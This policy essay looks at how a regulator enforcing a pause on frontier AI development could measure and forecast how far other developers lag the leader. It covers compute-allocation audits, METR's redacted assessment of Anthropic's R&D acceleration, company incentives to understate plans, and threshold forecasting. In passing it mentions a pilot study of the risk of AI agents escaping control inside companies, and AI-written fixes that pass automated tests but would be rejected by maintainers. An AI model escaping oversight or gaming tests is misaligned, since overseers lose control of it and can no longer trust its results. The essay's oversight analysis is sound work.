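Each internal score needs a date, and a good choice is the day the model becomes available to most of the company's employees. Evaluators have already used this date at Anthropic, and it marks when the model can start helping to build the next one. The alternatives are the release date, which doesn't exist for a model that never comes out, and the end of training, which is hard to define when a company keeps adding reinforcement learning.

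The share of research done by AI matters because it can change a company's pace. If Birch's models take over much of its research in February, a lag calculated from last year's progress will be too long. But companies measure AI's contribution in different ways. According to an article on 虎嗅网, Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 percent, while OpenAI's AI agents do 5.7 working days of work per researcher each day, up from half a working day. These two figures don't show which company has automated more.

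Asking the staff is easier but much less reliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May. It found that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

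### Accounting for every chip

Plans can change, so the regulator also has to see what developers are using their chips for. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) reported that on 17 September Anthropic called on companies across the industry to publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for all three.

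The AI Futures Project would have auditors check the last of these. Larsen and Dean set out a procedure for *verified compute allocation disclosures* in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the record includes the chip-hours, the owner, the code and the data, along with links to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it started. For work done for customers, the record shows the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company will train on the result.
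2. The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company also estimates how much hardware stood idle because it was broken, in reserve or newly delivered.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it counted as something other than capability research.
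4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample gives larger projects a proportionally greater chance of selection, so if 10 percent of the supposedly harmless computing power really went to capability research, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mislabeled project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would fall to 45 percent. The auditor would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from the company's own description.

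Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. That figure is an estimate, and nobody has yet tried the system against a real opponent. If it means 6 percent of a company's computing power, a run that needs 12 percent, as Birch's did in the earlier example, would be too big to hide, but a few months of small experiments could still be hidden.

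Lifland divides the auditor's job into two parts, confirming that the chips it can see did what the company claims and confirming that there are no others. The second is harder. An auditor can compare the company's inventory with suppliers' sales records and with the electricity its data centers use, but chips that a partner rents abroad may not show up in either. A company could also use another developer's public models for its research, and none of that work would run on its own chips.

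For a pause on Birch, the main limitation of these disclosures is that they cover only the past two weeks. They would show that a large run started on 10 January and, by early March, whether it had stopped, but they wouldn't have shown in November that Birch's board had approved the run.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An evaluator based at the company could have known in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a trial of Anthropic's plan to admit outside evaluators.

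According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a METR passage that also lists measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores of internal models, and forecasts of a future model's results. This information covers most of what a regulator would want to know about Birch.

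METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The public evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. By that measure, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

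Access clearly changed the result. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change in pace, and that the unreleased models rule this out. METR also had better evidence than staff opinion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees in informal polls said, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its own estimate for the company's progress was a sixth of that.

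The assessment also revealed a disagreement about a threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2 and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

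A company and a competent outsider can look at the same private data and disagree about whether a model has reached the danger threshold. Someone who sees only the public version may not even learn that it was a close call. A regulator may therefore be unsure when to trigger a pause, as well as how far behind the other developers are.

METR published its assessment on 5 November, 113 days after the date in question. The assessment took 78 days. Both periods are longer than Birch's 60-day lag, so the evaluators have to be in place well before the trigger.

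### What METR could not publish or check

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. But according to Bot Mutiny, readers can't see the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so they have to take METR's word for what these imply.

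Parliament has not obtained the full report either. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called them a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should want to see the full version and endorses a proposal to subpoena the company.

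Even METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore doesn't confirm the allocation that Anthropic published in September, which is the kind of figure that Larsen and Dean want auditors to verify.

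Money and careers can also create conflicts of interest for evaluators. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR itself notes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access, which wouldn't be a concern for an evaluator with a legal right of entry.

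An assessment of one company also can't show how far it is behind another, because that requires assessing both. METR has worked with several rivals at once before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside companies. Apart from exceptions that the report notes, none of them removed anything important to its conclusions. That is encouraging, but the pilot covered the risk of agents escaping control, and a company gives away much less by sharing information about that risk than by revealing how it trains its models.

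### When an honest answer can stop a run

METR was at Anthropic by invitation, and nothing it found could have stopped a training run. But if Birch's plan for April shows a model above the threshold, the regulator may halt the run, so Birch has a reason to understate the run's size or give a later date.

Birch could do this without lying. It could leave the size of the run undecided until the last week, reserve the chips for "customer service" and reassign them later, or put off the trial runs that would produce an awkward forecast. Managers who expect an inspector to read their forecasts may stop writing them down, which would hurt Birch's own safety planning as well as the regulator's.

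Fines deter outright lies only if the regulator catches enough of them. Suppose finishing the run is worth $1 billion to Birch, which loses this gain and pays a fine if the regulator discovers the lie. If the regulator catches half of all lies, a fine of $1 billion reduces the average profit from lying to zero. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to be $9 billion to do the same. Better detection is likely to be more practical than fines of that size, and employees who know the real schedule could help if the law protects them when they report it.

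The regulator could also give companies a reason to disclose their plans by forbidding any large run they hadn't disclosed at least 60 days earlier, so that leaving a run off the list would delay it. Companies would probably respond by listing every run they might want, so each entry should come with evidence of commitment, such as a chip reservation or an approved budget.

Birch also has to describe its prospects to other people. A company raising money wants investors to believe that its next model will be excellent and on time, but securities law punishes it for misleading them. If Birch has told its lenders to expect a leading model in April and the regulator to expect a minor update, an inspector can start with that discrepancy. Larsen and Dean would eventually put compute disclosures into companies' financial reports for a similar reason, since false statements there carry liability.

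### Keeping the information from rivals

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is plausible, though it is also a convenient argument for a company that would prefer not to publish. If Birch learned from Alder's trial runs which methods work, it could skip months of failed experiments, so a system meant to measure how far behind Birch is would help it catch up.

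Some of the five kinds of information are more dangerous to share than others. From a start date or a total for computing power, a rival could learn something about timing but nothing about how to build a model. Trial runs, training code and details of reinforcement learning could be directly useful to it. Averages offer little protection when there are only about five leading companies, because each can subtract its own figures and make a fair guess at the rest. Rivals who know each other's schedules may also find it easier to collude, or may speed up when they see how close the race is.

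Birch's plans should go to the regulator and not to Alder. Evaluators who work at both companies should be barred from taking a job at either for some time afterward. The regulator could publish the estimated lag, its range of error and the kinds of evidence behind it, much as METR published its conclusions. A court or legislative committee that has to check the regulator's reasoning should be able to read the rest in private.

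A government database of every frontier company's training plans would be a very attractive target for spies. The regulator can avoid creating one by leaving the detailed records at each company and sending inspectors to read them there. Its own file on Birch could then list only when the training run started, when it should end, how much computing power it will use and what score Birch expects.

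## Forecasting when a follower will reach the threshold

The regulator's file on Birch includes the score Birch expects from its planned run. Birch has a reason to understate that score, because a high one may force it to stop, so the regulator needs its own forecast. The regulator can extrapolate from Birch's past scores, calculate what score the run should produce, count the chips and methods the run will use, or ask a panel of forecasters.

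### Extrapolating a developer's scores

Extending the line takes only a few numbers. Take two more invented companies, Firm B and Firm C, and suppose that the danger threshold lies at 174 points on the ECI. Firm B's best model scores 168 and Firm C's scores 160. Both gain 14 points a year, and the *forecast horizon*, which is how far ahead the regulator looks, is six months. The forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of forecasts miss by less than 3. All these figures are illustrative. The chance that a company crosses within the horizon is

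P = Φ((*s* + *gh* − *T*) / *σ*)

where *s* is its score today, *g* its gain per year, *h* the horizon in years, *T* the threshold and *σ* the standard deviation of the error. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*.

Firm B's projected score is 168 + 7 = 175, a third of a standard deviation above the threshold, which gives it a 63 percent chance of crossing. Firm C's projected score is 167, or 2.33 standard deviations below the threshold, which gives it about a 1 percent chance. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, Firm B's projected score rises to 182 and its chance to over 99 percent, while Firm C's score rises to 174 and its chance to 50 percent.

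Even without a doubling, the choice of trend affects the forecast. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives Epoch AI's trend for the best models as 16.6 points a year and calculates 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight reasoning models.

| Pace and error | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, error of 3 | 63% | 1% |
| 13.3 points a year, error of 3 | 59% | 1% |
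| 16.6 points a year, error of 3 | 78% | 3% |
| 14 points a year, error of 6 | 57% | 12% |
| 28 points a year, error of 3 | Over 99% | 50% |

The regulator doesn't know which row applies. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the pace has doubled, and otherwise expects 14 points a year, Firm C's chance of crossing is about 11 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the pace has doubled. Testing Firm C's current model more carefully would hardly help, so the regulator would do better to find out whether Firm C is speeding up.

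The formula also assumes smooth progress, but developers improve in jumps as they finish new models. If Firm B's next large training run ends in month seven, its chance of reaching the threshold by month six is probably well below 63 percent, unless reinforcement learning brings an older model to the threshold first.

### How extrapolation has done in tests

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of predicting the benchmark scores of the best models. Each started from either the computing power used in training or the release date. Two predicted the score directly, and the other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then converted it into a score. The two measures used were Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and PC-1, the single number that best summarizes a model's results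 across many benchmarks.

They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in percentage points of benchmark score, a measure that gives large misses extra weight.

| Route to the forecast | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
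|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release dates and a general index were more accurate than those based on estimated computing power, which is convenient because outsiders know release dates. But an error of 8 points is large if the regulator's test has a pass mark. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. This matters more for Cedar than for Birch, which is two months from the threshold.

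In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by January 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was probably a little high. The paper's predictions of dates were much less precise. It predicted that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026, but its 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be useful to a regulator.

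Epoch AI used a similar test to choose among its curves for AI progress, comparing their errors over the following six months, the horizon in the Firm B example. Several curves predicted almost equally well, so the regulator can't tell from the record whether to extend a straight line or one that bends upward, and that choice could matter more than anything else for Firm C.

### Predicting the result of one run

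For a run that has already started, the regulator can use the developer's own method. A *scaling law* is a regular relation between the computing power put into training and the resulting loss. Its usual form is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large the run. The developer estimates *E*, *A* and *α* from its small trial runs, then puts in the size of the large run.

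Suppose Birch's trial runs used 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations and had losses of 1.30, 1.14 and 1.01. These fit a curve on which *E* is 0.50 and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fifth of the loss above *E*. The curve gives a loss of about 0.81 for the planned run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. That run is 200 times as large as the biggest trial, but developers have extrapolated further with success. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

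The regulator then has to convert the loss into a capability score. Ivanov fitted a formula for this to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts a model's ECI score from the finished model's release date and the loss of the underlying pretrained model, adjusted for differences in how developers split text into tokens. The formula explains 90 percent of the variation in scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula's typical error would be about 3 points, the figure used in the Firm B example.

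The date matters because developers keep getting more out of a pretrained model of a given quality. In Ivanov's data, scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. There is reason to doubt it, since OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, less than a year later.

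The first step of this method, from computing power to loss, is much more reliable than the second. The regulator could reduce the error by fitting the second step to Birch's own earlier models, though Birch may have only a handful. The regulator also needs Birch's plans for reinforcement learning, which it can't learn from the trial runs.

### Counting inputs

Counting inputs requires less access, since suppliers know how many chips a company has bought. The forecaster estimates how much computing power the company can use in a training run, multiplies it by the expected improvement in training methods, and compares the result with what the leader used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, estimates that training methods become about six times as efficient every year. If the leader needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a follower would need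 about 1.2 × 10²⁶ six months later and 5 × 10²⁵ after a year.

Forecasters have used this approach to estimate how many models a law will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 45 and 148 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. Nobody can check that range yet, and it doesn't identify which company will cross next. Kumar and Manning also found that a relative threshold would cover a much steadier number, with about 14 to 16 new models a year falling within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

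Research speed depends on inputs too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

A follower with as much labor (human and AI) as the leader but a quarter of the research chips would improve its methods at 54 percent of the leader's speed. Ten times the labor with the same number of chips would multiply progress by about 3.5.

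In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled to estimate how much labor must have grown. Better methods are only part of that progress, so they must be arriving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Labor is only one input into better methods, so it must have grown by more, perhaps 4 to 9 times. Keeping up this speed takes still more labor as the easier ideas run out, and Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold increase. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and each step depends on an assumption about how labor and chips combine.

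Tadepalli disputes how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, but a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips. Counting the extra chips separately reduces AI's share to less than half. If extra chips caused much of the speed-up, a follower's chip orders should give the regulator months of warning before it speeds up. If AI caused most of it, a follower could speed up as soon as it had a good enough model, and the regulator would have to watch how its researchers work.

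### Asking a panel

A panel can consider things the formulas omit, such as a failed run or the departure of a research team. But forecasters have a poor record on AI, and they have underestimated progress on well-known questions. In 2021, professional forecasters in a contest organized by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems would be about 13 percent by June 2022, but the actual best score was 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament, experienced forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025.

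AI models have had trouble with similar forecasting questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested leading models on scientific advances that came after their training data ended. Given multiple-choice options, the best model chose the correct mechanism for an advance 79 percent of the time. The models correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 44 to 53 percent of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57 percent of the time. These results date from May, and newer systems are much better forecasters, so a regulator should test the current ones before dismissing them.

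The panel should see the confidential file, whoever its members are. Most public forecasters of AI have had to rely on released products alone. A panel with access to Birch's trial runs might do considerably better, but there is no public record to confirm this.

### Trend breaks

Straight-line forecasts of AI progress have done poorly in recent years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI scores sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. Three breaks in trend since then show what kinds of mistakes a regulator could make.

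Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures, leaving out one internal model. On that trend, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. The faster rate amounts to a fall of about 0.12 in the nine months to November, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. A forecast based on losses from before February 2026 would have been badly wrong within months.

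The meaning of the break is less clear. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, METR estimates that progress accelerated by a factor of four to ten, depending on the fit. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. Three METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers. OpenAI may have made much of its earlier progress in this skill, which the indexes reflect but pretraining loss doesn't. Mowshowitz also cautions that the held-out text is small, that between models OpenAI changed how it splits up text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact.

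gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the fast fall is a one-time recovery, and a regulator that extended it would stop companies unnecessarily. If AI is now producing the improvements, the fall could continue or steepen. The next two or three models should help to distinguish these explanations, but a regulator with a decision to make in March might not have them yet.

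In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend line, a level the line predicted for five months later. Anthropic had fitted the line, which rises 13.6 points a year, to the internal index scores of its best models through Claude Opus 4.6. In the Firm B example, there is less than a 3 percent chance that a score exceeds the forecast by that much. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the line, so at first Mythos Preview could have looked like an outlier.

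METR later used scores from unreleased models to conclude that the change in pace was real. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a one-time jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. METR's own figure was 1.9 times. Over six months, the difference comes to about 2 points, which could decide a case like Firm B's.

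The other break is in time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's *50 percent time horizon* as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At the old rate, the horizon would have been about 7 hours by then and would not have reached 27 hours until late 2027.

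METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison isn't exact, and longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. In *METR time horizons now 10x year*, one commenter observes that the horizons for 50 and 80 percent success, which used to move together, have started to separate. A regulator would have to decide which horizon matters, because a model attacking a hospital doesn't need an 80 percent success rate if it can try again.

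A regulator that watches only the scores of finished models will also be late to notice a change in pace. If Firm C's pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, its scores will take about five months to rise 6 points, or two standard deviations, above the old trend. Firm C would cross the threshold one month later. The losses of its unfinished runs could give an earlier warning if someone were collecting them.

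### Why a follower may not keep the leader's pace

A forecast for a follower also requires a guess about how much the follower will benefit from the leader's work. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford to reach a given capability (the access effect), and those with the most chips can go further than before (the performance effect). Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first at the leading companies and then spread, while the leaders stay ahead.

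A pause on Alder alone would suspend the performance effect for Alder but not the access effect for Birch. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing power needed to match Alder's model falls by about a quarter in 60 days. Birch also has a general idea of what works and can distill whatever Alder has released. Reasoning models spread quickly in this way. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model of comparable ability, using far fewer chips.

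But knowing that a method works doesn't guarantee quick progress with it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks the ECI trend down by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, again by a factor of about two. The same kind of improvement may have reached the two companies a year apart, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. On this reading, Anthropic's recent speed comes from large-scale reinforcement learning, not from AI doing Anthropic's research.

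A regulator would want to know which account is right because they lead to different forecasts for the next follower. If nostalgebraist is right, a company that hasn't yet made the change could still double its pace, but one that has shouldn't be expected to double it again. Cotra's account has no such limit, because AI that speeds up research leads to better AI. Cotra calculates that simply extending this feedback would produce superintelligence within a year. Even METR found several plausible readings of much of the private evidence, so an outsider is unlikely to settle the question.

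Some followers may be slower because they have too few chips for both experiments and a large training run, lose researchers to richer companies, or lack the customer data that helps a leader improve its products. In Ivanov's figures, the best open-weight models gain 3.3 points a year less than the best models overall, so they have been falling further behind even though their developers are free to copy published methods.

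The follower's own recent scores are the best starting point, because they already reflect most of these advantages and handicaps. The regulator should then adjust for specific changes, such as a large new cluster or the loss of access to a leader's models. Assuming that every follower improves at the leader's pace would overstate the risk from most open-weight developers, and would have failed to predict Anthropic overtaking OpenAI.

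### From a general score to a specific danger

The threshold in the Firm B example is a number on a general index, but the danger is something specific, such as breaking into a hospital. General ability, as measured by PC-1, accounts for around 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, according to earlier research that Pimpale and colleagues cite. They also cite David Owen's finding that forecasters can use computing power to predict average performance over many tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. A regulator worried about one kind of attack has a problem closer to predicting performance on an individual task.

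A model's success rate at a particular task usually follows an S-shaped curve as its general score rises. Suppose models that score 170 succeed at the hospital test 10 percent of the time and those that score 178 succeed 90 percent of the time. A developer whose models improve by a steady 14 points a year would go from occasional to routine success in about seven months, and one whose models improve by 28 points a year would take about three and a half.

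The regulator can't draw this curve until some models pass. On 1 March, only Alder's model has passed and several others have failed, so the regulator may know only that the danger begins somewhere between the best failing score and Alder's. If this adds an independent uncertainty of 2 points to the forecast error of 3, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Firm B's chance falls only from 63 to 61 percent, but Firm C's rises from 1 to nearly 3 percent.

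Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched, which Lewis doubts. Designers also choose new benchmarks to distinguish among current models, so an apparent acceleration in AI may partly be a change in the tests. Lewis suggests that this could explain why the ECI and time horizons both began rising faster in 2024.

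The criticism is strong against claims that one model is twice as capable as another, but weaker against a threshold, which only requires that models above the line be more dangerous than those below it. Lewis accepts that the order of the scores is roughly right. But the regulator also extends the trend into the future, so it needs the spacing between scores to stay regular, or at least to know when the tests have changed.

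How well the index works depends on the danger. It suits software attacks fairly well because a program can check whether an attack succeeded, which makes the skill easy to train and measure. The accelerations that Epoch AI found were concentrated in programming and mathematics for the same reason, and progress may have been slower elsewhere. Helping someone make a biological weapon involves laboratory work and judgments that are harder to check, so a model's ECI score could rise a long way without much change in this risk. The risk could also rise without much change in the score if a developer trained a middling model on specialized biological data.

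Automated research falls in between. Models now do very well on programming tasks with clear answers, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. One study in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code fixes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Yet Anthropic's research has sped up, so a company can gain a lot from models that still fail at some of the job. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. For this danger, that share is probably the better thing to forecast.

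For each danger, the regulator should forecast the result of a specific test and use the general index to check whether the forecast is plausible. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That is a good reason to test Birch's latest checkpoint on the hospital network rather than infer the result from a curve.

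### Scoring the forecasts

The regulator should publish in advance how it will judge its forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the company crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 63 percent for Firm B scores 0.14 if Firm B crosses and 0.40 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The regulator should also compare its forecasts with those from a simple rule, such as extending a company's scores from last year in a straight line, to check whether the extra information from its inspectors and experts is helping.

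The regulator can't learn much about the accuracy of its forecasts from a few years of yes-or-no results. With five companies and two forecasts a year, it has ten results annually. If it gave all ten a 63 percent chance, it should expect about six crossings, but anything from four to eight would be unsurprising. The results also aren't independent, because one new method can speed up every company at once. Comparing predicted scores with actual scores is more informative, because it shows how far off each forecast was. If the error is 3 points, about a third of the forecasts should miss by more than that. If half do, the regulator has been too confident, and it should widen its error estimate before issuing another order.

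A pause also makes forecasts harder to check, because a company that has stopped can't show whether it would have crossed the threshold. The regulator would mostly see results for the companies it considered safe, so its record could look excellent even if it had stopped several others by mistake. It should therefore make and seal forecasts every quarter, including when no pause is in force, so that most can be checked against a real outcome. It can also predict the loss and test scores at a run's next checkpoint and check those predictions within days. When Birch resumes its run after the pause, the finished model would provide a late check on the March forecast, as long as Birch followed its original plan without using anything it learned in the meantime.

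## Setting the cutoff and keeping it current

Firm B has a 63 percent chance of reaching the threshold within six months. Firm C has a 1 percent chance, or 50 percent if its pace doubles. To decide which companies to stop based on figures like these, the regulator has to choose how far ahead to look and what probability is too high.

### How far ahead to look

The forecast horizon has to reach at least to the end of the pause, because the order is meant to stop any company that would otherwise cross before then. It also has to allow for the time the regulator needs to act, since the evidence is already some weeks old when the order takes effect. The shortest workable horizon is therefore

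*h* = *L* + *a*

where *L* is the length of the pause and *a* is the time from collecting the evidence to binding the company. If the evidence dates from 30 January and the order takes effect on 1 March, *a* is 30 days. For a 90-day pause, the horizon is then 120 days, or about four months.

The six months in the Firm B example would suit a five-month pause. With the same scores, the same threshold of 174 and the same 3-point error, the shorter horizon changes the forecasts a good deal:

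| Company and pace | Chance of crossing within six months | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Firm B, 14 points a year | 63% | 33% |
| Firm B, 28 points a year | Over 99% | 87% |
| Firm C, 14 points a year | 1% | Under 1% |
| Firm C, 28 points a year | 50% | 6% |

A regulator that reviews its list every month could arguably use a shorter horizon. If it can bind a company within 30 days of a review, a company it leaves off today only has to stay below the threshold for 60 days, which covers the wait for the next review and the time to bind it. Firm B has an 11 percent chance of crossing in that time, so it could perhaps carry on for now. This would spare some companies a needless stop. But it relies on the regulator never running late, and a company that finishes a large training run between reviews can gain several points at once. The shorter horizon makes most sense for a company whose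 unfinished models the regulator is already testing.

### How likely is too likely

Suppose that binding a company that would not have crossed costs *W*, and that failing to bind one that does cross costs *M*. If the chance of crossing is *p*, binding the company costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average and leaving it free costs *pM*. Binding is cheaper when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

and the right-hand side is the *cutoff probability*, the forecast chance at which a developer becomes bound. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the cutoff is 50 percent. If missing a crossing is three times as costly, it is 25 percent, and if it is nine times as costly, 10 percent.

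With a cutoff of 25 percent, the regulator would bind Firm B at either pace and for either length of pause. It would bind Firm C only at 28 points a year, and only for the six-month pause. Averaged over both paces, Firm C's chance of reaching the danger threshold within six months is as high as 25 percent only if the regulator thinks the pace is about as likely to double as not.

The ratio of three is only an illustration, and the real ratio is very hard to estimate. Suppose stopping Birch for 90 days costs $300 million, whether or not the forecast was right, and a second dangerous model adds a 1 percent chance of a $120 billion disaster. The average harm from a crossing is then $1.2 billion. Subtracting the $300 million cost of a stop leaves $900 million for *M*, which is three times *W*, so the cutoff is 25 percent.

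If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, the cutoff falls to 2.5 percent. If it is 0.1 percent, the average harm is $120 million, less than the cost of the stop, and the regulator shouldn't bind Birch even if it is certain to cross. People who work on AI risk disagree about this chance by more than a factor of ten, so better accounting won't settle where the cutoff should be. The legislature should choose the ratio and defend it. The formula can at least show what a proposed cutoff implies. For example, anyone who wants 50 percent is treating a needless stop as being as bad as a missed crossing.

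### Several small chances

Deciding company by company can hide a large total. Suppose the regulator leaves five companies free because each has only a 10 percent chance of crossing. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41 percent.

Although each of the five developers was unlikely to cross the threshold, the chance that at least one would, causing the pause to fail, was nearly 50%.

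Whether that justifies binding all five depends on how the risks combine. If each dangerous model adds a separate risk, leaving the five developers free costs $600 million on average, using the figures for Birch, while stopping them costs $1.5 billion. The regulator should then accept the 41 percent risk. But a single crossing might wreck the pause, for instance if Alder refused to stay stopped while a newcomer overtook it. If the first crossing costs $5 billion, however many follow, leaving all five free costs about $2 billion on average, so stopping them is better.

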